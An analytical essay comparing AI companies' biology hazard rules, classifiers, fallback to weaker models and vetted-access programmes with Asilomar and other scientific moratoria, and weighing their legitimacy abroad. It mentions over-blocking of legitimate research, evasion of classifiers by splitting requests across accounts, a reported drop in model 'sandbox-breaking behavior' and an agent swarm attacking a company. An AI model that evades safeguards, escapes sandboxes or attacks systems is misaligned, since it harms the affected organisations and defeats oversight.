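# Scientists' self-imposed limits on dangerous research as precedents for AI developers' hazard rules

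## What AI developers withhold, and what legitimacy abroad means

A hazard rule is an AI developer's own rule on which dangerous knowledge or help its models withhold, and from whom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have such rules for biology, chemistry and computer security. These companies are American, but people use their models in almost every country. Company staff, rather than legislatures, write the rules. Staff decide, for instance, that a model may explain how vaccines work but may not help redesign a virus, and that decision applies to a student in Jakarta as well as one in Boston.

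Defenders and critics of these rules both argue from three earlier restraints, in which scientists or companies limited dangerous work although no law required it:

- In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. This moratorium, an agreed and temporary halt, lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded safety precautions for most of the work.
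- In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research (legitimate research whose results could also serve to cause harm), recommended that two journals leave key methods out of papers on H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012 for what became a year, and the board changed its mind in March, after which the journals published both papers.
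- In 2009 five companies in gene synthesis, the commercial manufacture of DNA to a customer's order, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders and customers by a common protocol. Membership is voluntary, so a company outside the consortium can skip the screening wherever national law allows it.

How far any of these resembles an AI company's rule depends on what the rule does to an actual request.

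### One request, step by step

Suppose a gene-therapy researcher in Lyon asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released to the general public on 9 June 2026, how to alter the shell of an adeno-associated virus so that it carries a gene into liver cells. Gene therapists use these small viruses as carriers, so the question is routine in her field. But it resembles an example that Anthropic gave on the day of the launch to explain its caution. The company had tested models of this class on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a shell. The models did better than specialised protein models without explicit training for the task, and Anthropic worried that the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

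Her request goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those that fall under a hazard rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write a "constitution", a collection of rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. They then develop training data from those rules and train the classifier on it. When the question from Lyon comes in, nobody looks up the rule, and the classifier applies what it learned from the examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of such techniques, warns that a classifier may interpret its constitution incorrectly. The rule applied to users can therefore differ from the one Anthropic's staff wrote, and only testing shows by how much.

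Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign, and clearly benign. The classifier blocks all the clearly harmful and dual-use requests it recognises. It also blocks some very likely benign requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

A simple model, which is not Anthropic's own, shows why a developer might block a question that is very likely harmless. Let *p* be the chance that a request serves a harmful purpose, *M* the harm done by helping with it if it does, and *B* the harm done by turning away a harmless user. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking and *pM* from answering, so blocking does less harm on average whenever *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *M*). If *M* is a million times *B*, the cut-off is about one in a million, and a great many innocent questions about viruses will be above it.

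A developer can narrow such a block by changing how bad it considers a miss compared with a false alarm, or by building a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, so that fewer harmless ones get a *p* above the cut-off. Building a better classifier is an engineering problem, but the ratio of *M* to *B* is a judgement about how much research it is acceptable to lose to over-blocking in order to make a catastrophe less likely. People in Lyon might judge that differently from people in San Francisco.

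When the classifier flags the researcher's question, the system sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing, and tells her it has done so. This is called fallback. The substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as capable but less able in biology than Fable, and so less able to help a malicious user. In the model above, fallback lowers *B*, since a harmless user still receives something, and a lower *B* makes a wider block easier to justify. But the researcher, who has an answer and perhaps a good one, cannot tell how much better the withheld answer would have been.

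A patient attacker can still break a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps or spread the steps over several accounts, a weakness the Frontier Model Forum also lists. Partly for that reason, Anthropic announced at the launch that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it could look for attacks that run across many requests. Anyone who uses Fable 5, even for questions unrelated to biology, therefore accepts some monitoring.

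### The biology rule from June to November 2026

At launch, Anthropic had Fable fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and in August the company wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the rerouting at the time. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a selection of bioweapons questions. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that narrower block because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with highly risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. Whether the models do raise the danger is a question for outside evidence. Few customers will have noticed the rule, since the company's early data showed no fallback of any kind in more than 95% of sessions.

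Anthropic was open about the fact that blocking so broadly also had a commercial benefit. A crude classifier that blocked nearly all biology let the company sell Fable 5 for everything else while it worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

US export controls suspended access to the new models in June (HLTH, 2026). Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which benign uses to allow. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the classifier and released the result on 7 August. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. After the change, Fable 5 would usually help users interpret a lab result, understand symptoms or learn biology in a course, and doctors could get more support on clinical tasks. The classifier still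 blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) likewise described the change as reducing false positives while still barring dual-use work.

The 85% figure counts fallbacks across Anthropic's products, and many of the people who ask an AI model about biology are presumably patients, students and clinicians. Fallbacks could therefore drop sharply without changing anything for the researcher in Lyon, and nothing changed for her. Anthropic wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company attributed the reduction to a more accurate classifier, not to a greater tolerance for risk, and said it had checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

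Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, again by Anthropic's count. The August comparison started from a different model, so multiplying the two percentages would be a mistake. In computer security, Anthropic similarly blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

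### Vetted access

The researcher in Lyon needs vetted access to get the stronger answer. Vetted access, which companies often call trusted access, means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed identity checks on users as an experimental or proposed technique. By autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both running vetted access schemes for biologists.

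Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives participants access to Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable, and to Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. In June Anthropic planned to admit a small number of researchers and remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for them. In late August it said that it was building the programme in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The same announcement offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but warned biologists and chemists that they would stay limited to Opus-class models. In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that enrolment would open soon. By 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations pursuing beneficial biomedical work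 could apply to the programme, which the company had recently expanded. By then Anthropic was offering to relax the biology safeguards rather than remove them. Security teams have a parallel route, which has had three tiers of access since 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

OpenAI built its arrangement around a separate model, GPT‑Rosalind, which specialises in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the model in April, at first only for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first. OpenAI requires applicants to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have governance and controls against misuse, and confine the model to approved users in a secure environment. Yunyun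 Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, told reporters that the aim was to maximise use while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview phase and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. Biologists who do not qualify can still use OpenAI's general models, with a free plugin that connects them to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

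The evidence about Google's practice mainly concerns its methods. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which found that every member company's published safety framework included training models to refuse harmful requests and automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. Only some members' frameworks included classifiers trained on explicit rules, staged release or blocking by country. Google's framework therefore included at least the first two techniques as of July 2025, but the Forum's finding doesn't establish which biology topics Google's Gemini models withhold, or from whom, as Anthropic's announcements do for Fable.

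Instead of screening each question with a classifier, developers can vet the person who asks it, or more often her employer. This is probably the better test for dual-use work, where the same question can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. But it favours applicants with a compliance office and a name that a reviewer in California will recognise. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reliable credential checks are complex and may create barriers for legitimate users. It adds that sanctions lists, the usual basis for blocking by country, often do not match where the threats are.

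### What legitimacy means

Even if Fable's blocks do keep a weapon out of somebody's hands, one could still ask what gave Anthropic the right to decide. Political theorists treat this as a question of legitimacy, a word they use in two senses that Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). A rule-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make the rule, whether or not people accept it. It has sociological legitimacy if those affected believe it has that right. A popular dictator may lack the right to rule even though people believe he has it, and people may doubt a health authority's right to order a quarantine that is justified.

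The distinction matters a good deal for a rule that crosses borders, because evidence for one kind of legitimacy is poor evidence for the other. French biologists' continued use of Claude is no evidence that Anthropic has a right to set limits for them. It is also weak evidence that they believe Anthropic has that right, since people put up with many things they don't think are rightful.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a part in making the decisions that govern them, and output legitimacy comes from those decisions solving their problems. Hazard rules rely heavily on output legitimacy. Anthropic argues for a broad biology block on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, and if the block prevents a catastrophe, people in Lyon benefit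 as much as anyone. The expert consultation in August and the invitation to users to send feedback provide some input legitimacy, but Anthropic picked the experts and made the decision itself.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good results alone cannot make private rule-making legitimate in the sociological sense. His main evidence is social media. Platforms made it much easier for people to reach an audience, but people still came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules of speech. Better procedure helped only partly. Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions and gives reasons, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such a body can legitimate how a company moderates speech, but does not explain why the company should hold that power at all. He sees the constitutions and guardrails of AI developers as another case of private companies exercising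 power over the public under rules the public did not write. He proposes making the rules in venues that a political community already accepts as authoritative, giving reasons in a form that the local public finds credible, and guaranteeing an impartial review of decisions.

Abiri's diagnosis fits hazard rules fairly well, but his remedy fits less well when a rule applies abroad. He wants rules to have an author whom a political community recognises as its own, and a rule that applies almost everywhere does not belong to any single community. Each country could write its own version, which he seems to favour, but a danger such as an engineered pathogen can spread beyond the country with the loosest version. It is also uncertain whether the social media experience carries over, because nearly everyone has views on what people may post online, while few people outside biology will ever encounter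 a block on virology.

Buchanan and Keohane had this difficulty in mind, although they were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought that requiring a global democracy was too demanding, because none exists, and that accepting the consent of governments was too lax, because some governments do not represent their people. Under their standard, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution, and it should respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own stated goals and procedures. It should also disclose enough for outsiders to evaluate it and contest the terms on which it is held accountable. They treat most of these as matters of degree, so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them more fully. An AI company is a harder case than any they considered, because governments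 did not create it and have no seats on its board.

Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) offers a closer parallel to companies. It examines private forestry certification schemes, which set logging standards without state power. A scheme has only the authority that buyers, producers and environmental groups grant it. They may grant it because the scheme benefits them (pragmatic legitimacy), because they think it is right (moral legitimacy), or because they no longer imagine an alternative (cognitive legitimacy). Most acceptance of AI companies' rules abroad looks pragmatic, since people accept the rules in order to use the model. Such acceptance lasts only until someone makes a better offer. Unlike the forest owners in Cashore's cases, who signed up to the standard itself, the researcher in Lyon signed up for a product.

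The more effective a hazard rule is, the more it needs legitimacy, and both depend on what alternatives users have. Some would say Anthropic's rule needs no legitimacy because the company governs nobody. It sells a service, it leaves part of the service out, and no one has a claim on its best model. This argument mostly holds if an equally good model without the block is on sale elsewhere, or if anyone can download one as an open-weight model, whose parameters people can run beyond its developer's control. The rule is then a choice about a product, and questions of legitimacy hardly arise, but it also prevents very little. If only a few companies make models this capable and they withhold much the same things, a biologist abroad faces something that works like regulation, and she has no vote on either the companies or the government that helped design the vetted route.

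### Four questions for any restraint

These accounts disagree on many points, but in each, a private rule's standing depends on facts that can be looked up. Four questions cover most of those facts, and they apply to both a 1974 moratorium and a 2026 classifier.

1. **Who is bound?** People need much less authority to limit themselves than to limit others. A biologist who stops her own experiment needs nobody's permission, and consent, the hardest condition for any private rule-maker to meet, comes free. With a hazard rule the people who write it and the people who feel it are mostly different. On the day that Fable 5 began handing other biologists' requests to a weaker model, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had already used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

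2. **Who adopted it abroad?** Adoption is the best evidence there is that foreigners recognise a rule, provided that they could have declined it. A national academy, a ministry or a company that takes up a rule on its own authority lends it some of that authority. Receiving a rule because it came attached to a product lends it none. When OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to organisations worldwide in September, more people abroad gained access under the rule, and the rule's authors stayed the same.

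3. **What interests drive it?** Buchanan and Keohane's demand that an institution keep to its stated goals is hard to judge without knowing what else its makers stand to gain. The interests around the biology rule point in several directions. Blocks annoy paying customers, which suggests that Anthropic means what it says about danger, yet the broad block of June also brought the product to market sooner. Anthropic is becoming a biology company as well. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reported that it runs a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said that the laboratory is not for drug discovery specifically. None of this shows bad faith, but a rule-maker that may come to compete with the people it restricts has to meet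 a suspicion that a disinterested one would not.

4. **Who can check that it works?** Output legitimacy is worth nothing to people who cannot find out what the output is. The two kinds of error in a hazard rule are also unequally visible. A wrongly blocked user knows it, because the system tells her. A dangerous request that slipped past the classifier leaves no trace that the public can see, and neither does an attack that the classifier prevented. The figures of 85% and 40% concern only the visible kind of error, and both come from the company that made the rule.

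## The view that AI firms are doing what biologists did in 1975

People who defend hazard rules by appeal to Asilomar argue roughly as follows. The scientists who develop a technique see how it could go wrong long before legislators do. If they wait for a law, somebody will already have done the dangerous work, so they should hold back voluntarily, explain why, and promise to reconsider once they know more. Outsiders have a reason to believe the scientists are sincere, because they give something up by holding back. A ministry or a foreign academy can also examine their stated reasons and adopt the same restraint.

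Anthropic's broad biology block of June 2026 fits this description fairly well. No law required the block, and the company published its reasons for it and soon narrowed it.

The claim that insiders see a danger first is easy to support from the 1970s. Donald Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975 and had to issue the American rules a year later. He later admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that when he was given the task, he had barely heard of restriction enzymes, the proteins biologists use to cut DNA.

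It is harder to say whether others will follow. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, a story from the American programme Planet Money, described the slowdown that some AI leaders want as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does, for fear of being left behind. He offered Asilomar as a case in which biologists solved a similar problem. The biologists did slow down and other countries did write rules, but how much this precedent helps AI companies depends on why those things happened.

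### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried about what would happen if such molecules got into *E. coli*, the bacterium that laboratories use most, which also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as reagents and had not learned a microbiologist's precautions.

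In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) looks to Asilomar for lessons about AI risk. She reports that at a conference on nucleic acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. A majority of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), the meeting's chairs, wrote to the Academy's president that some of the new molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that a committee study the problem.

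The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. They planned an international conference for the following February, then realised that might be too late. Other scientists were about to try putting pieces of herpes virus into bacteria, and somebody would have finished such an experiment before the conference. This is probably the best evidence for the view that insiders have to act first, because even a ten-month wait for a meeting was too long, and a statute would have taken longer.

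On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* printed a letter from eleven scientists, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. Both involve plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes:

- Type 1 was the construction of new plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, into bacterial strains that lacked them. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to antibiotics that doctors use, unless the same combinations already existed in nature.
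- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. Bacteria might spread such molecules among people and so increase the incidence of cancer.

The eleven also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists who complied would postpone or abandon some worthwhile work.

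The signatories gave up less than the moratorium's fame suggests. Four of them, Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, had been joining toad or fruit-fly DNA to the DNA of bacteria or their viruses, but the signatories asked only that colleagues weigh plans for work with animal DNA carefully. Still, they included themselves in the request, and they named the experiments precisely enough for scientists in other countries to know whether their own were included.

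Many scientists protested, but Grace and the National Library of Medicine both report that everyone observed the moratorium. This is hard to verify because no one inspected the laboratories, but it is plausible. The pause covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months, and the leading figures in the young field had signed the letter. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, so American scientists who broke the moratorium also risked displeasing their funder.

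### Four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The usual figure of about 140 presumably leaves out most of the journalists. On either count, about a third of the participants came from outside the United States.

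None of the participants came as official delegates, because the organisers had not sought any. They invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, people the session chairmen picked, and experts on the hazards. To encourage participants to speak frankly, they kept attendance small and promised to use the tape recordings only for archival purposes, although reporters were in the room.

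Groups of specialists had met beforehand to write papers on the hazards in each area of the research. One session dealt with law and ethics, but the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. During free hours, some participants held workshops on how to construct bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory, and this idea made agreement possible. At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a provisional statement. On the fourth, the participants debated each section, proposed changes and voted by show of hands.

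An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with precautions. Grace names James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen as having voted against the organisers' document. Watson and Cohen had signed the call for a moratorium seven months earlier, so the conference didn't depend on unanimity even among the people who had started it.

### Matching containment to risk

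The organisers revised the text after the meeting, and the Academy approved it in May. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), has two core principles. Scientists should make containment part of the design of every experiment, and the containment should be as effective as the estimated risk requires.

Containment came in two kinds. Physical containment meant cabinets, filters, air locks and good habits at the bench. Biological containment meant working with bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory, and with vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign DNA, that could not spread to other hosts. The organisers sorted experiments into four levels of risk and assigned measures of both kinds:

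| Risk | Typical experiments | Physical containment | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA of bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | Combining DNA of bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing ones, with safer ones as they became available; the safest available for animal DNA |
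| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses; unsorted DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Only ones with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe danger to health or the environment | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste | Only ones that had passed rigorous tests |

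The biologists in 1975 judged some experiments too dangerous for anyone to do yet. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Simple arithmetic, which the organisers did not write out, shows why physical and biological containment work well together. The number of bacteria that survive outside the lab is the number in the culture, multiplied by the fraction that escapes and the fraction of those that survives. Ten litres of dense culture hold about 10¹³ bacteria. If one in a million escapes, ten million get out. If only one in 100 million of those survives, a standard NIH later adopted, the expected number of survivors is 0.1. A weaker strain can therefore make up for a less secure lab, and Berg and colleagues allowed some virus experiments to move down a level once safer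 bacteria existed. The arithmetic also explains the limit on volume, since ten times the culture means ten times the survivors.

In 1975 nobody knew how dangerous an engineered organism would be if it survived outside the laboratory. The organisers of the Asilomar conference ranked mammalian DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, a sensible guess based on little data. They wrote that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", that precautions should be strictest at the beginning, and that scientists should adjust them as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed. Someone who thought the estimates were wrong could still accept the scheme and argue for moving an experiment up or down a containment level.

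### How NIH took over the rules

In October 1974, before the Asilomar conference, NIH set up the advisory committee that the eleven had requested. The committee held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately after the conference. On its advice, NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules while the committee wrote more detailed ones.

That took until December 1975. A first subcommittee produced a draft, and the full committee revised it in July. Critics wrote in, mostly to complain that the rules were too lax, and a second subcommittee wrote another version. The members met in La Jolla, compared the three texts and voted item by item. When their chairman telephoned Fredrickson to tell him the national rules were ready, Fredrickson replied that he wanted a public hearing. Many scientists resented this, since NIH had long had the authority to set conditions for its grants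 without asking anyone else. Fredrickson still held the hearing, in February 1976, and invited lawyers, ethicists and consumer representatives to advise him.

When NIH (1976) issued the guidelines on 23 June, it said they replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, biologists had to use a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

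NIH could enforce the guidelines through its funding. They bound its own laboratories and everyone who worked on its grants or contracts. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies remained free to ignore the guidelines. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

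Fredrickson's reasons for hurrying matter to the case for voluntary restraint. US law required an environmental impact statement, which could have taken years, and he issued the guidelines before finishing one. By the spring of 1976, he recalled, the voluntary agreements from Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists", and some towns were threatening rules of their own (Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon convened a board of citizens). The agreements had lasted a little over a year, long enough for a public body to write rules and attach them to grants, and Fredrickson evidently doubted that they would last much longer.

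The moratorium was temporary, as promised, but the NIH rules that followed it proved difficult to change. Within six months, Fredrickson thought they needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that a weakened laboratory strain was very unlikely to start an epidemic. NIH had already calculated that if engineered bacteria made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their natural relatives, they would fall to one in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days. Yet the guidelines contained no procedure for revision, and the new version, which exempted many experiments, took effect only in January 1979, perhaps two years after the evidence had stopped supporting the old rules.

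Fredrickson still defended the original decision, writing that uncertainty about a risk was a compelling reason for caution and that scientists should respond the same way next time. He was probably right. But the episode is better evidence about how voluntary rules spread than about whether they can stop something dangerous, which it did not test because the organisms turned out to be mostly harmless.

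### Why other countries acted

NIH said in its draft impact statement that it wanted foreign laboratories to follow its guidelines. On the day NIH released them, William Gartland, who ran its recombinant DNA office, left for Geneva to brief a World Health Organization advisory committee. He was also due to meet officials in Britain and at the European Molecular Biology Organization. NIH sent copies of the guidelines to every embassy science attaché in Washington.

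The Asilomar organisers asked individual scientists to use their proposals as a guide only until national bodies had written their own codes. They removed a plan for monitoring laboratories' compliance from the published statement, partly because it suited mainly American institutions. They left each country to arrange enforcement.

Britain began its own review before Asilomar. After the letter of July 1974, the board that advised the government on its research councils appointed a working party under Lord Ashby, which reported in January 1975, a month before the conference. The Asilomar statement cites the Ashby report as an example of what national bodies were doing. Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council in Cambridge was also one of the conference's five organisers. The rules that British biologists later followed thus came out of an effort that Britain had helped to start.

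Ashby's group concluded that the research should continue under rigorous safeguards, with a code of practice and a central advisory service, and that legal controls would be unreasonably difficult to introduce. Ministers were less sure about ruling out legal controls. According to Hansard (1975), Parliament's official record, the education secretary Fred Mulley announced in August 1975 that a second working party, under the public health scientist Robert Williams, would draft the code and consider stricter controls for the most hazardous experiments. He promised to consult employers and trade unions, and asked scientists to hold off on work that experts had already identified as seriously hazardous. His request came seven months after Ashby's group had reported and almost six months after the Asilomar conference had ended the biologists' own pause.

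No group like a trade union represented laboratory staff at Asilomar, where scientists discussed the risks to staff largely without them. In December 1975 a member of Parliament pressed Mulley on how Williams would consult the unions (Hansard, 1975). The government treated the matter partly as one of safety at work, so technicians and cleaners had a claim to be heard and the state had a law it could use.

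In August 1976 the government accepted the general principles of Williams's report, which Hansard (1976) summarises. The draft code required more precautions for more hazardous experiments, as at Asilomar. But the report also recommended that laboratories start an experiment only with the knowledge and agreement of a central advisory group. The scheme would be voluntary at first, and regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act would require laboratories to notify the group of planned experiments. Because the act applied to companies as well as universities, it gave Britain a way to cover industry that NIH lacked, since NIH could rely only on its grants.

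The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group got its first members in December 1976. The list in Hansard (1976) includes academic geneticists and virologists, people from the chemical company ICI and the drug maker Beecham, the head of the microbiological laboratory at Porton Down, and John Maddox of the Nuffield Foundation. Employee representatives were to be added later. Fredrickson thought the British system was quite different in form from his own. The Americans had written an extensive code, while the British preferred minimum rules that would develop case by case, like the common law.

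Britain changed who advised, who had to comply and how experts reached decisions, but kept the idea that containment should match risk. It needed no American permission, because ministers answered to Parliament and the research councils paid for much of the work. British officials could accept the biologists' reason to act and improve on their draft without accepting that a meeting in California had any authority over Britain.

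The European Molecular Biology Organization, a body of scientists that ran fellowships and courses, had no power over national laboratories. It set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which could advise laboratories in smaller countries on the merits of the American and British rules. Its authority to do so came from its members' standing, much as at Asilomar, and each government still had to decide whether to adopt any rules.

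Scientists' attendance at a meeting is poor evidence that their government has accepted any limits. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar and helped make it international, but they could not commit their government, which was then building up a secret biological weapons programme that drew on the new genetics. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a scientist defected in 1989.

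### AI developers' appeals to Asilomar

For about a decade, AI researchers have claimed to follow the biologists' example. In 2015 Grace compared the two fields and found one large difference in the biologists' favour. Leading biologists had raised the alarm over recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers then rarely led action on AI risk. Much of that difference has since disappeared.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers and company leaders to the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. They agreed on 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The venue suggested a comparison with the 1975 meeting, but the biologists had agreed on which experiments to postpone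 and what sort of safety cabinet the others needed. The 2017 principles named no experiment that anyone had to give up, and no funding agency made them a condition of its grants.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. In explaining the decision, the company referred to long-standing debates in biotechnology and computer security about responsible publication. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The restraint was voluntary, temporary and publicly argued, which fits the comparison with Asilomar. However, few others followed OpenAI's example, and two researchers at Brown University published their own reproduction of the full model in August, before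 OpenAI released it.

Anthropic drew on biology most directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, which resemble NIH's P1 to P4. As a model became capable of more serious harm, it would move up a level, and Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. In May 2025 the company applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, with safeguards that included classifiers to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Fable's biology rule can therefore be traced to laboratory containment. However, government agencies wrote the biosafety levels, while Anthropic wrote its own levels and judged which of them its models had reached.

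### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Comparisons with Asilomar became common again in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to develop new AI capabilities more slowly. He cited models' growing role in building their successors and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable model for about two weeks that summer.

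In both Amodei's proposal and the 1974 letter, people at the front of a field publicly asked their rivals and themselves to hold back, but Amodei asked for less. Berg and colleagues named two types of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to stop them. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he named no kind of training that should stop. He also wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese ones allowed, as Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) explains, and he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China to protect that lead. The 1974 letter set no such condition. Chinese readers of Amodei's essay would therefore be more likely to see themselves as competitors than as colleagues being asked for help, which is how foreign readers of the 1974 letter could see themselves.

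Amodei offered more verification than the biologists did. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work in its offices with badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. They could publish their findings, and the company could remove only material sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. Berg's moratorium depended on trust and on gossip between laboratories. Outside evaluators are a better check than either, provided that the company keeps its word about publication.

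Most commentators who drew the comparison doubted it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* included an argument that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* contrasted the academy and the scientists of 1975 with today's very rich businessmen, who warn of techniques that only their own companies understand and control. El Español's point is more damaging for acceptance abroad, because a biologist in another country in 1974 could check the warning against her own knowledge and voice any disagreement at the conference, while few people outside the leading AI companies can do the same for a frontier model. This is presumably one reason Amodei offered to let evaluators in.

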